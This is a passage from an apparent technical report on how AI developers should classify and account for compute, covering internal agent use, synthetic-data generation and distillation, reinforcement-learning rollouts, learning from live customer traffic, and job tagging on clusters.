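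The median also doesn't show how unevenly researchers use agents. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If the top tenth used at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940, more than one and a half times the median. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would have understated the total. In its September figures, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

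Usage with a list price of $2,400 normally costs the company much less than $2,400 in compute, because the price also has to cover other expenses, including the development of the next model. An unreleased model has no list price, so someone has to assign one. The company can also delay internal work until hours when customers are asleep and chips would otherwise be idle.

If compute costs 30% of the list price, which is within the range that Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 allow, the $600,000 becomes $180,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 90,000 chip-hours, enough to run about ten chips per researcher continuously for a year.

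An account of the compute split should value internal use at cost, and can give the value at list prices in a note. Revenue lost by using chips internally isn't a payment, so adding it to an account of spending would make the parts add up to more than the bill. There is a case for using the higher figure when chips are scarce. If paying customers are waiting, the company gives up revenue by letting its researchers use the chips, and the list price is a fair measure of that loss. Rao described Anthropic's choice to keep compute for its own staff this way.

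If compute is sorted by purpose, researchers' use of agents belongs with research, even when it runs on the same machines as customers' requests, because the company runs it only to develop models. The salary of a researcher who writes code for an experiment is a research cost, and it would be odd to classify the cost differently because an agent wrote the code. Anyone who reduces the nine categories to two, research and development and serving, should therefore count the researchers' share of internal use as research and development.

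The rest of internal use needs to be classified more carefully, because agents have spread through the whole company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token output grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Using an agent to review a contract isn't research, but engineering is difficult to classify, since one engineer may work on training software in the morning and on a customer's problem in the afternoon. Tagging use by project would therefore work better than tagging it by department.

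An agent can also launch jobs that cost much more than its own inference. If it uses $50 of inference to write and launch a trial run of 2,000 chip-hours, the internal use is $50 and the experiment costs $4,000 at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI reports that researchers in January mainly used agents for research and infrastructure code, and that their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs then grew notably. An agent that monitors a training run all night could reasonably count as part of the run, but it is simpler to keep all agents under internal use and tag them with the run they serve.

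For now these amounts are probably small compared with the compute that experiments use. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who each used $180,000 of compute a year. The total would be $180 million, or about 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion the company committed to compute for 2026. Five more monthly doublings would raise it to more than 11% of that budget. Growth will presumably slow before long, but an account that counts researchers' agents as serving could soon leave a substantial part of research compute out of the research total.

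## Synthetic data and distillation

Researchers' agents are probably still a small item in compute budgets, but generating synthetic data can already take more compute than training on it. When a large model generates training data for a much smaller one, generating the data often takes several times as many operations as training the smaller model.

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). When those outputs are written answers, the student learns from synthetic data.

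### The steps of a pipeline

Suppose a developer wants a small model, the student, to solve math problems. A program assembles prompts, for example by combining a textbook passage with an instruction to write a problem and solve it. The teacher model generates an output for each prompt. The developer then filters the outputs, using a program that checks the answers or another model that grades them, and trains the student on the outputs that pass.

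| Step | What happens | By operation | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The teacher reads the prompt | Inference | Data generation |
| Generate | The teacher writes an output | Inference | Data generation |
| Filter | A model grades the output, or a program checks it | Inference, or no model at all | Data generation |
| Train | The student learns from the outputs that passed | Training | Pretraining or post-training |

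Some developers also train the model that will write the data. That job is training by operation, but its purpose is to produce data.

When a teacher model generates training data for a student model, generation usually finishes before the student's training starts, so the two jobs are easy to tell apart in a log. Reinforcement learning mixes generation and training within a single run.

### The ratio of generation to training

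The rules of 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter per token are enough to estimate how the compute divides between the teacher and the student.

- Writing one token takes 2 × the teacher's size.
- If the developer keeps only a fraction of the output, each kept token takes 2 × the teacher's size ÷ the fraction kept.
- Training on that token once takes 6 × the student's size.

Dividing the second line by the third gives the ratio of generation to training:

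teacher's size ÷ (3 × student's size) ÷ fraction kept

For a mixture of experts, "size" means active parameters.

If a teacher model has 300 billion parameters, its student has 30 billion, and a filter keeps one output in four, each kept token takes 2.4 trillion FLOP to generate and 0.18 trillion to train on, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If the developer classifies this compute by operation, about 93% of it counts as inference, even though all of it was used to make the student.

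The result is sensitive to each input. If the student trains on the data three times, the ratio falls to 4.4 and inference's share to 82%. If the developer keeps only one token in 16, as AI 2027 guessed for OpenAI, the ratio rises to 53. If the teacher is the same size as the student and the developer keeps every output, generating the data takes only a third as much compute as training the student.

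The formula leaves out the compute used to process prompts and filter outputs. The teacher uses about 2 FLOP per parameter on each token it reads, so a prompt as long as the output doubles the generation compute. A judge with 30 billion parameters that reads every output once would add only a tenth to the generation compute in the example. But many judges now generate long reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take far more compute than generating the outputs.

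In an extreme case, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate two post-training datasets and a 32-billion-parameter model to judge them. At list prices, the first dataset cost $15.56 to generate and $1,052.67 to judge, and the second cost $12.64 to generate and $2,111.78 to judge. For the first dataset, the judge produced 56 times as many tokens as the generator. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each input and output token, judging that dataset took about 31 times as much compute as generating it and cost 68 times as much. An account that recorded only the generator's compute would miss nearly all of the cost of this data.

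### What generation has cost in practice

The Allen Institute for AI, which made Olmo 3, has also published costs for a coding agent with 32 billion parameters. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the teacher works on each task twice. The teacher first receives a random function from a code repository and a vague instruction to fix something related to it. It changes the code and describes the change. On the second attempt, it receives only this description and tries to reproduce the change. A program measures how many lines of the first change reappear in the second, and the researchers can use this score to filter the data. The student then trains for three passes on the records of these attempts, called trajectories.

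Shen and colleagues compare the cost per trajectory for several ways of running a teacher model, assuming an Nvidia H100 costs $2 per hour. The last row describes an older pipeline, SWE-smith.

| Teacher | Generation | Training | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, through its developer's paid service | $0.036 | $0.056 | 39% |
| GLM-4.6, through its developer's paid service | $0.114 | $0.056 | 67% |
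| GLM-4.5-Air, on the researchers' own rented chips | $0.131 | $0.056 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through its developer's paid service | $0.467 | $0.056 | 89% |

Training costs the same in every row, but generation's share of the cost ranges from 39% to 89%. Even with the same teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, generation cost 3.7 times as much on rented chips as through the paid service. The service can probably keep its chips busier because it combines requests from many customers. The split in spending between training and generation therefore depends partly on where the developer bought its inference.

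Making a model that matched an earlier agent, DeepSWE, took 960 H100-hours in total. At the 70% share, about 670 of those hours went to generation. But the team generated more than 200,000 trajectories for its general datasets alone, which would take about 13,000 hours at its own rate of 0.065 hours each. The 960 hours are a fair estimate of the compute someone else would need to make such a model, but they understate what the institute used. An account of the institute's compute should include all the generation, whether or not a model was trained on the results.

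Shen and colleagues also found that filtering made little difference in tests with up to 7,400 trajectories. Students trained on attempts that reproduced none of the original change's lines did about as well as those trained on perfect matches. If that held for the 300-billion-parameter teacher above, the developer could keep every output, which would cut the ratio from 13 to 3.3 and inference's share from 93% to 77%. The researchers warn that filtering may matter once a model has learned what unfiltered data can teach it.

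Synthetic data also plays a growing part in pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The French company PleIAs and several European universities produced it, mainly with fine-tuned versions of a 12-billion-parameter model, and trained four small models on it. The project used 16,044 H100-hours, 67% of them for generation and 31% for training. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 hours. If all of those hours were for generation, the remaining 4,659 generation hours went to trials, which count as research experiments.

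SYNTH also shows that the formula can underestimate generation's share of chip-hours by a wide margin. One of the students has about 600 million parameters and trained on 158 billion tokens, or two passes over the data. The formula predicts that generation took 3.4 times as much compute as training this student, but it took 7.3 times as many chip-hours (6,145 against 843). Some of the difference must come from prompts and discarded outputs, and most of the rest probably comes from lower chip utilization during inference.

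Producing synthetic data can take less compute than training the student when the generator is small and the student is larger. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a generator that produces new versions of existing text. Training and running the generator took 26.7% of the chip-hours for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

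The largest datasets rely on this kind of rewriting. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. DatologyAI's paper *BeyondWeb* (2025) says that rephrasing takes less compute than having large models write new text from scratch. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If a 3-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a student with 10 billion active parameters, and the developer keeps every output, generation takes a tenth as much compute as one pass of training, or a fifth counting the compute to read the original text.

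### How much of the teacher to charge to the student

So far, the student's compute has included the teacher's inference but not the teacher's training. A developer could also attribute some or all of that training to the student. This doesn't change the company's total, because the teacher's training is already counted once, in the period when it took place. It matters a great deal when measuring a particular student's compute or deciding whether distillation saves compute.

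Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this question with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In their form of distillation, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token in existing text, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Because the teacher generates no text, the developer has no outputs to discard, and the ratio of teacher inference compute to student training compute is the teacher's parameter count divided by three times the student's.

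Their formula for the total cost has three parts. With the usual approximations of 2 and 6 FLOP, it is:

6 × student's size × student's tokens
\+ *a* × 2 × teacher's size × student's tokens
\+ *b* × 6 × teacher's size × teacher's tokens

The first part is the student's training, the second is the teacher's inference and the third is the teacher's training. Setting *a* or *b* to 0 leaves that part out of the total, and setting it to 1 counts it in full. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count than 2 FLOP per parameter, because attention takes a significant share of the compute in small models. They then ask whether distillation or ordinary training on text without a teacher gives the better model for the same total compute.

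| *a* | *b* | When this fits | Which method gives the better student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The teacher exists, and its stored probabilities serve many students | Distillation, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| 1 | 0 | The teacher exists for another reason, such as serving customers | Distillation, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| 0 | 1 | The teacher needs training, but many students will reuse its stored probabilities | Ordinary training |
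| 1 | 1 | The developer trains the teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |

Distillation never gives a better student than ordinary training with the same total compute when that total includes the teacher's training. If the teacher's training is left out, distillation can give a better student until the compute budget is large enough for ordinary training to match it.

Counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total also affects how a developer should design the teacher. When the total includes both training and running the teacher, the best teacher grows with the compute budget until it is slightly larger than the student, then stops growing because a larger one would take too much compute to run. For students of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of a small budget (around 10²¹ FLOP) should go to training the teacher. With a very large budget (around 10²⁵ FLOP),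 the best plan uses about as much compute to train the student as to run the teacher, and much less to train the teacher. The budgets extend far beyond those in the experiments, so the figures for the largest ones are extrapolations.

The formula allows values of *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, although Busbridge and colleagues analyze only the four cases in the table. A developer might choose a value in between when customers also use the teacher. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter teacher trained on 10 trillion tokens, then wrote 4 trillion tokens for the student, of which the developer kept 1 trillion, and processed another 36 trillion for customers. The developer could count a tenth of the teacher's training compute toward the student, because the 4 trillion tokens written for the student are a tenth of the 40 trillion the teacher processed after training.

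| Teacher's training charged to the student | Student's total cost | Student's own training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7% | 93% |
| A tenth | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4% | 55% |
| All | 20.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% | 12% |

The rest of the compute in the last two rows is the teacher's training. The same student takes eight times as much compute in the last row as in the first, and the compute is mostly training in the last row but almost all inference in the first.

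Allocating the teacher's training compute by use gives a figure that keeps changing. If customers later run another 40 trillion tokens through the teacher, the student's share of its use drops from a tenth to a twentieth and the student's total compute falls to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although nothing about the student has changed. It is simpler to ask whether the company would have trained the teacher without the student. If so, the student's total should include the teacher's inference but not its training. If the company trained the teacher solely to produce students, all of the teacher's compute should be allocated to them. The answer will sometimes be unclear, for example when a company trains a very large model, decides that it is too expensive to serve and uses it only as a teacher. The main figure should then follow the company's original plan, and a note can give the total with the teacher's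 training included.

### Sharing one dataset among several students

Developers often train several models on the same synthetic data. For example, Arcee used one mix of 10 trillion tokens for both of its smaller Trinity models. If each model's published compute figure includes generating the whole dataset, adding the figures together counts that generation more than once. For SYNTH's four models, this would overstate the total by more than 18,000 chip-hours.

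It's All Training avoids the problem by dividing the 6,145 hours equally, so that each model pays for 1,536. The total for the 600-million-parameter model is then 2,379 hours, including 843 for its own training. This method is easy to check, but it charges a model that made less than one pass over the data as much as a model that made two. Dividing by the tokens each model trained on would raise the 600-million-parameter model's share slightly, to about 1,660 hours. It would cut the share of the largest model, which trained on only 50 billion tokens, to about 520. (This is approximate, because one of the four models divides text into tokens differently.)

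The choice of how much generation compute to count affects how efficient synthetic data appears to be. The researchers trained an otherwise identical model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which took about 945 hours. The SYNTH model took 11% fewer hours without generation, 2.5 times as many with a quarter of the generation included, and 7.4 times as many with all of it. The researchers report that SYNTH beats filtered web data at equal compute, but this is true only if generation is excluded. Excluding it makes sense for someone who downloads the public dataset, but not for the team that used 6,145 hours to generate it.

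Each new student also lowers the earlier students' shares, so a developer that divides the generation compute among them would have to keep revising its old figures. It is better to treat the dataset as a product with its own compute figure. The developer's account records all of that compute once, under data generation, in the period when the chips ran. Each model's report gives the model's own training compute and lists the datasets it used, with the full compute used to generate each. Readers can then divide the generation compute however they like, and later models don't change the record.

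### Outputs from another company

A developer can also buy a teacher model's outputs instead of running the model itself. The seller records the compute as serving, because a customer paid for it. The buyer gets training data and uses almost no compute of its own to produce it.

Suppose a company buys 100 billion tokens from another company's 300-billion-parameter model at $10 per million and trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them once. The seller uses 6 × 10²² FLOP to generate the text and receives $1 million. The buyer uses 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train the student, which costs about $33,000 if its chips reach 30% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour. The buyer's FLOP account includes only training, even though data generation makes up 97% of its spending on the student.

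Both versions are correct, but the one in FLOP omits most of the compute used to produce the student. The buyer should therefore report purchased outputs in a note, with the price and the number of tokens. If it knows roughly how large the teacher is, it can also estimate the operations used to generate them. Anyone totaling the industry's compute should exclude these estimates, because the seller has already counted those operations.

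Partial omissions of this kind are common even in careful accounts. SYNTH's 16,044 hours exclude 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples that the team used to train its own generators. The paper reports these calls separately. They produced 133 million tokens, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the dataset's token count, so the omission hardly matters. A similar omission would matter much more for Arcee, because an outside firm generated trillions of tokens for its models.

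Companies that sell access to their models often forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Some customers do it anyway, and they have good reason not to report it. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic said 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who used its models in violation of its policies or terms of service. Fried adds that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, but the disclosed figure doesn't separate distillation from other violations.

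If the same percentage applied to the second quarter alone, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, these customers would have paid between $580 million and $810 million in three months. How much of that bought training data for other companies is unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the figure covers customers whom the company identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It therefore includes violations unrelated to training, and perhaps some permitted use by the same customers, but leaves out distillation that Anthropic did not detect. These customers' share of serving compute could also be higher or lower than their share of revenue, depending on which models they used and what they paid.

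Anthropic should keep this work under serving in its own split, even if the experts are right. The work also doesn't belong in Anthropic's self-improvement share, since the outputs went into other companies' models. Those companies' accounts, rather than Anthropic's, would mislead an overseer, because a developer that relied heavily on another company's outputs could report a small training run, almost no data generation and a surprisingly capable model.

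## Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a model generates data and learns from it within a single run. By contrast, when a developer buys a teacher model's outputs, one company generates the data and another trains on it. Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run may do only inference, even though the run's sole purpose is to train a model.

### One step of the loop

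A reinforcement learning run repeats four steps, often a thousand times or more.

1. Some of the chips run the current model on a batch of tasks and write several rollouts for each, for example eight attempts at the same programming problem.
2. A program scores each rollout by checking the answer, running tests on the code or passing it to another model for grading.
3. Other chips update the model. In a common method, the training program compares each score with the average for the same task and makes the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more likely.
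4. The training program sends the updated parameters (also called weights) to the generating chips, which use them for the next rollouts.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass their tests and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the update reinforces the two successes with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the failures with a weight of 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The training program described in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) drops such groups and generates replacements. The compute used to generate the dropped groups still counts toward the training run, just as the compute used for a teacher model's rejected outputs counts toward data generation.

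The two groups of chips usually work at the same time. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system in which a small program on an ordinary processor passes finished rollouts to the updating chips and new parameters back to the generating ones. Rollouts vary so much in length that waiting for all of them to finish before each update would be wasteful. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. The generating chips switched to new parameters in the middle of a rollout, so a single rollout could contain parts written by several versions of the model.

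A company that generates synthetic data offline can stop before training and still have a dataset to use later. Reinforcement learning rollouts, by contrast, lose value quickly as the model changes, and the INTELLECT-3 system discards any rollout generated by too many versions of the model. This is a good reason to classify all of a run's compute as post-training, though the share used for generation is worth recording separately.

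### A quarter of the operations, most of the chip time

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so a run that trains once on every token it generates spends about 25% of its operations on generation. Generation's share of chip time is usually much larger, because it uses chips less fully. The utilization figures below are assumptions.

| Part of the run | FLOP per parameter per token | Assumed utilization | Relative chip time | Share of chip time |
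|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 2 | 5% | 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 | 73% |
| Updating | 6 | 40% | 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 | 27% |

Utilization is low during generation because a model generates one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many rollouts in parallel gets more use out of each read, but memory speed usually remains the limit. A training update can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists.

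*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case in which Nvidia's H20, a chip whose memory is fast relative to its arithmetic, generates 64 answers at once. At 80% of its peak memory speed, the chip reaches 12% of its peak arithmetic speed. The same calculation gives 5.6% for an Nvidia A100, which can do about twice as many operations for each byte it reads. The assumed 5% is therefore reasonable for some chips and too low for others.

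Utilization can also fall far below 5%. In one test in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the average speed per chip fell from 13.71 trillion FLOP per second to 0.11 trillion as the last long answers finished. For a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, utilization would fall from 1.4% to 0.01%.

The assumed 40% for updating looks optimistic. Beam's pretraining reached a steady 21%, and a later training stage reached 13.7% on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on texts of up to 512,000. The report gives no figure for reinforcement learning, which also involves long texts. If updating reached only 20%, generation's share of chip time would fall from 73% to 57%.

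Some papers report the division of time directly. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generating rollouts took nearly 70% of the total time on average, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 60% to 70% as a general figure. In the main example in *CTRL* (2026), where the same chips alternate between generation and updating, updating took 39% of each step and switching took 5%, which leaves about 56% for generation. These figures are all below the 73%, but generation takes most of the time in all three papers.

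The 25% figure also depends on assumptions. If the run discards half of its rollouts, generation accounts for 40% of the operations. Updating on long texts often includes recomputing intermediate results, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and would lower the 25% to 20%.

Training software may not record generation at all. *Planner-R1* (2025) estimates training compute from the utilization reported by VERL, a widely used program, and notes that VERL reports utilization only for the updates. In the simple example, an account based on these logs would omit a quarter of the operations and nearly three quarters of the chip time.

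### How developers divide their machines

When one group of chips generates rollouts and another updates the model, anyone can calculate the compute split from the number of chips in each group. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 20 machines to generate rollouts and 8 to update the model. Training the 7-billion-parameter version used 7 and 2, respectively.

Other papers report quite different divisions. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers through their screens, and *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of general language models. *RollArt* (2025) presents a training system tested on 128 chips. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs for coding agents at Amazon.

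| Run | Generating | Updating | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, largest setup | 8,576 chips | 1,920 chips | 82% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 7 machines | 2 machines | 78% |
| RollArt | 96 chips | 32 chips | 75% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 20 machines | 8 machines | 71% |
| Qwen-CUA | 256 chips | 256 chips | 50% |
| Amazon, most runs | 8 chips | 8 chips | 50% |
| Thomson, large model | 80 chips | 128 chips | 38% |

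These shares count both busy and idle chips. At Amazon, the updating chips spent 65% to 78% of their time waiting for data in three of the four groups of runs. If the generating chips were always busy, generation took 74% to 82% of the busy chip time in those groups, even though the chips were divided evenly between generation and updating. The waiting time is still part of the run, so it affects only the split between generation and updating within post-training.

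Olmo 3's updating machines also waited 75% of the time. Excluding this waiting raises generation's share to 93% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. Olmo 3 reports that inference took about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model, which matches this calculation. For the larger model, it reports about 5 times as much, but the same calculation gives 10. A footnote adds that updates took 125 of every 1,000 seconds in a broadly representative run, which would imply a ratio of 20 for the larger model. The machine counts are much safer to quote than any of these ratios.

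The number of chips used for updating can depend more on memory than on speed. The Olmo team used the smallest group of chips that could hold the larger model during training, even though that group sat idle most of the time. Thomson's settings spread a single copy of the large model over all 128 updating chips, so memory may also explain why Thomson's run is the only one in the table with more chips for updating than for generating.

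Chip prices can change the shares again. RollArt ran some of its rollouts on H20 chips, which are cheaper than the H800s it used for updating, so its 128 chips cost about 83% as much per hour as 128 H800s. Generation therefore accounted for about 70% of the cost, compared with 75% of the chip-hours.

Beam shows how much a company's account can depend on how it treats these runs. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 20.2 days, not counting 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, or about 3.0 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 7.1 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. By contrast, Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs took about 9% as many chip-hours as its final pretraining runs.

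About 80% of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning generated rollouts. If Reflection classified the 10 million chip-hours from these two stages by operation, about 56% would count as inference, although none of that inference served customers, but all would count as training if it classified them by purpose.

### AlphaZero

Self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, can make the imbalance much larger. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's AI chips) generated games while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. The version published in *Science* in 2018 gives 16 training chips instead of 64. In both versions, about 99% of the chips generated games.

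The main reason is that AlphaZero searched before each move, exploring many possible continuations and using its network to evaluate the positions it reached. If it ran the network 300 times for each move and trained once on the resulting position, generation would take 600 operations for every 6 spent on training, or 99% of the total. A language model that writes an answer without search runs once per token, so generation accounts for a far smaller share of its operations.

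The share of chips is only a rough guide to AlphaZero's share of compute, because it used two very different generations of TPU. Google designed the first generation only to run trained models, and those chips calculated mainly with whole numbers. Since a FLOP is an operation on numbers with decimals, a strict count of FLOP would leave out most of the work of generating games.

Nobody outside DeepMind was using AlphaZero during this run, and the games served only to train it. But if compute were classified by operation, nearly all of it would count as inference.

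AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also played test games. Each new version played the best earlier one and took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. These tests belong to training rather than evaluation because their results determined which version produced the next training data.

### Graders, environments and ordinary processors

In many runs, a second model grades the rollouts. The Olmo team used a 32-billion-parameter judge, but only for chat tasks, which made up about a fifth of the training prompts. When the model in training is the same size, the judge needs about as many operations to process a rollout as the model needed to generate it. If the judge processed the chat rollouts in full and they were of average length, it would have added at most about a quarter to the operations used for generation. The proportional increase in chip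 time would be smaller, because processing existing text uses chips more fully than generating it.

Beam's judge did much less work on software engineering tasks, because it reviewed only attempts that had already passed their tests and read the final code change rather than the whole rollout. The run used 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for updates, which add up to almost exactly the 10,500 that Reflection reports, so the reported total probably leaves out the judge's chips.

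A grading model can also provide the entire learning signal. Reflection trained two specialized versions of Beam and then merged them by distillation. The student generated rollouts and learned to match the token probabilities of one of the two teachers. Since the student and teachers are the same size, roughly 2 parts of the operations go to generating rollouts, 2 to running the teacher on them and 6 to updating the student. Inference therefore takes 40% of this stage, compared with 25% in a run that needs no grading model.

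Each rollout that writes code or uses tools also needs somewhere to run commands, so developers give it a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Sandboxes usually run on ordinary processors. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. The Qwen-CUA run kept up to 2,000 environments active on separate machines.

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the AI chips in three groups of training runs at Amazon. The estimate depends on whether they split the cost of shared machines according to the processors or the memory that each job requested. In the runs sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action, so much of the money went to capacity that was reserved but idle.

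Slow tests can keep AI chips waiting for results, which can cost more than the processors that run the tests. In runs with one set of tests, the updating chips spent 8% to 11% of their time waiting for the tests to finish. These were half of all the chips, so the delay took about 4% to 5.5% of total chip-hours. With two sets of tests, the delay took 38% of the updating chips' time, or 19% of total chip-hours. Faster tests wouldn't necessarily save all of this time, since the chips might then have to wait for other rollouts.

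Scoring often runs outside the main cluster. The Olmo team tested code on Amazon's cloud service, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving the whole scoring system to a separate cluster. An account of the main cluster's chip-hours would omit this work. An account of spending should include its cost under post-training, and an account in FLOP or AI chip-hours should note if it leaves the work out.

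### Products that learn from their customers

In all of these runs, the developer generates rollouts to train on them. When a developer trains a product on its customers' use, the same inference that produces the training data also serves a paying customer. A documented case is Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that training on live use made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in a customer's code and customers 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

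Suppose a similar product processes 12 billion tokens for customers in one cycle. Its developer trains once on 2 billion of those tokens, then tests the new version with another 2 billion tokens. For each parameter, serving takes 24 billion operations, training 12 billion and testing 4 billion, a total of 40 billion. The developer could divide these operations in three ways.

| Treatment | Serving | Model development | Development's share |
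|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything as serving | 40 billion | 0 | 0% |
| Count requests used for training as training | 20 billion | 20 billion | 50% |
| Count requests as serving and only the extra work as development | 24 billion | 16 billion | 40% |

If a company counted everything as serving, it could improve a model several times a day and report no development compute for it, which would make the figure useless to an overseer. This method has some appeal for a company that sees frequent updates as product maintenance, and it requires no record of which requests became training data.

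The argument for counting reused requests as training is that they replace rollouts. Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but its developers find users much harder to simulate than computers, and live sessions remove the need to simulate them. If a company moved from simulated tasks to live ones without counting the reused requests as training, its reported development compute could fall even though its model learned just as much.

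But it would also mean that if a company trained on more of its existing traffic, it would report less serving even though it answered just as many customers. Its cost per customer would appear to fall for the same reason. Because Cursor's feedback is noisy and each update needs a large batch, the reused requests could be a substantial part of the total.

It is best to count only the extra work as development in the main account, since the company would have answered the customers anyway. If the company also tags the reused requests, an overseer can see both figures, which are 40% and 50% in the example.

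The rule is harder to apply when a company changes its service to learn more. If it generates two answers to a request and shows the customer only one, the unseen answer is post-training if it was generated to provide a comparison for learning. If the company offers a free product mainly to collect training data, even the answers people see may belong to post-training, because the company would not have generated them otherwise. A product that also attracts paying customers is much harder to classify, and the company should state which rule it used.

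## Measuring, pricing and adding up: a worked account

Sorting rules are useful only if a company keeps records detailed enough to apply them. Turning those records into an account takes six steps:

1. Tag each job when someone submits it.
2. Log the chip-hours the job occupies.
3. Sort the job into a category.
4. Price its chip-hours.
5. Allocate idle and shared capacity.
6. Reconcile the total with the bill.

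Consider a fictional company that paid $10 billion for compute last year. It contracted for 4.65 billion chip-hours, equivalent to about 530,000 chips running all year. Of these, 1.4 billion were on newer chips at an average of $2.50 an hour, and 3.25 billion were on older chips at an average of $2.

### Tagging jobs at submission

A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, records who submitted a job, how many chips it requested and when it ran, but usually not what it was for. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes existing schedulers as working from "a thin layer of structured metadata". The person or agent submitting a job therefore needs to enter its category, the model it concerns and any larger run it supports. The scheduler can reject jobs that lack these tags.

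Without tags, someone has to guess each job's purpose afterwards. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines hardware failures on a cluster that received more than 1.4 million GPU jobs. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not use the scripts that launched the jobs, so they treated names containing "model" or "train" as a sign of machine learning. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses keyword rules to sort an academic cluster's jobs into training, batch inference, serving and "others". Such rules are good enough for studying failures or energy use, but they would work badly for separating experimentation from training, because a trial run and a final run may both have "train" in their names.

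*Managing Shared Cloud Costs*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, an association of people who manage cloud spending, recommends tracking how much of the cost is tagged. Counting tagged jobs instead can greatly overstate how much compute is tagged. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more machines were only 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the GPU time. A company with the same mix could tag every smaller job, more than 96% of the total, and still leave most of its GPU time untagged.

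Careless tags are harder to find than missing ones. If the submission form has a default category, that category will grow because people leave the default selected. The usual signs are a team whose jobs all have the same tag, or a category that jumps the week someone changes the form.

### Logging chip-hours

For most jobs, the calculation is the job's running time multiplied by the number of chips assigned to it, as in Konishi and colleagues' method.

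A serving job needs a second calculation. It may run for months and answer paying users, free users and the company's own agents on the same chips, so the company has to use the request log to divide the job's hours among them. Dividing by token count is inaccurate, because writing a token takes more chip time than reading one. Suppose it takes ten times as much. Customers send 8 million tokens and receive 2 million, while internal agents, which keep rereading long records of their work, send 9.5 million and receive 0.5 million. Each group accounts for half of the tokens. If each written token counts as ten read tokens, the total is 28 million for customers and 14.5 million for agents, so the company should assign 66% of the hours to customers.

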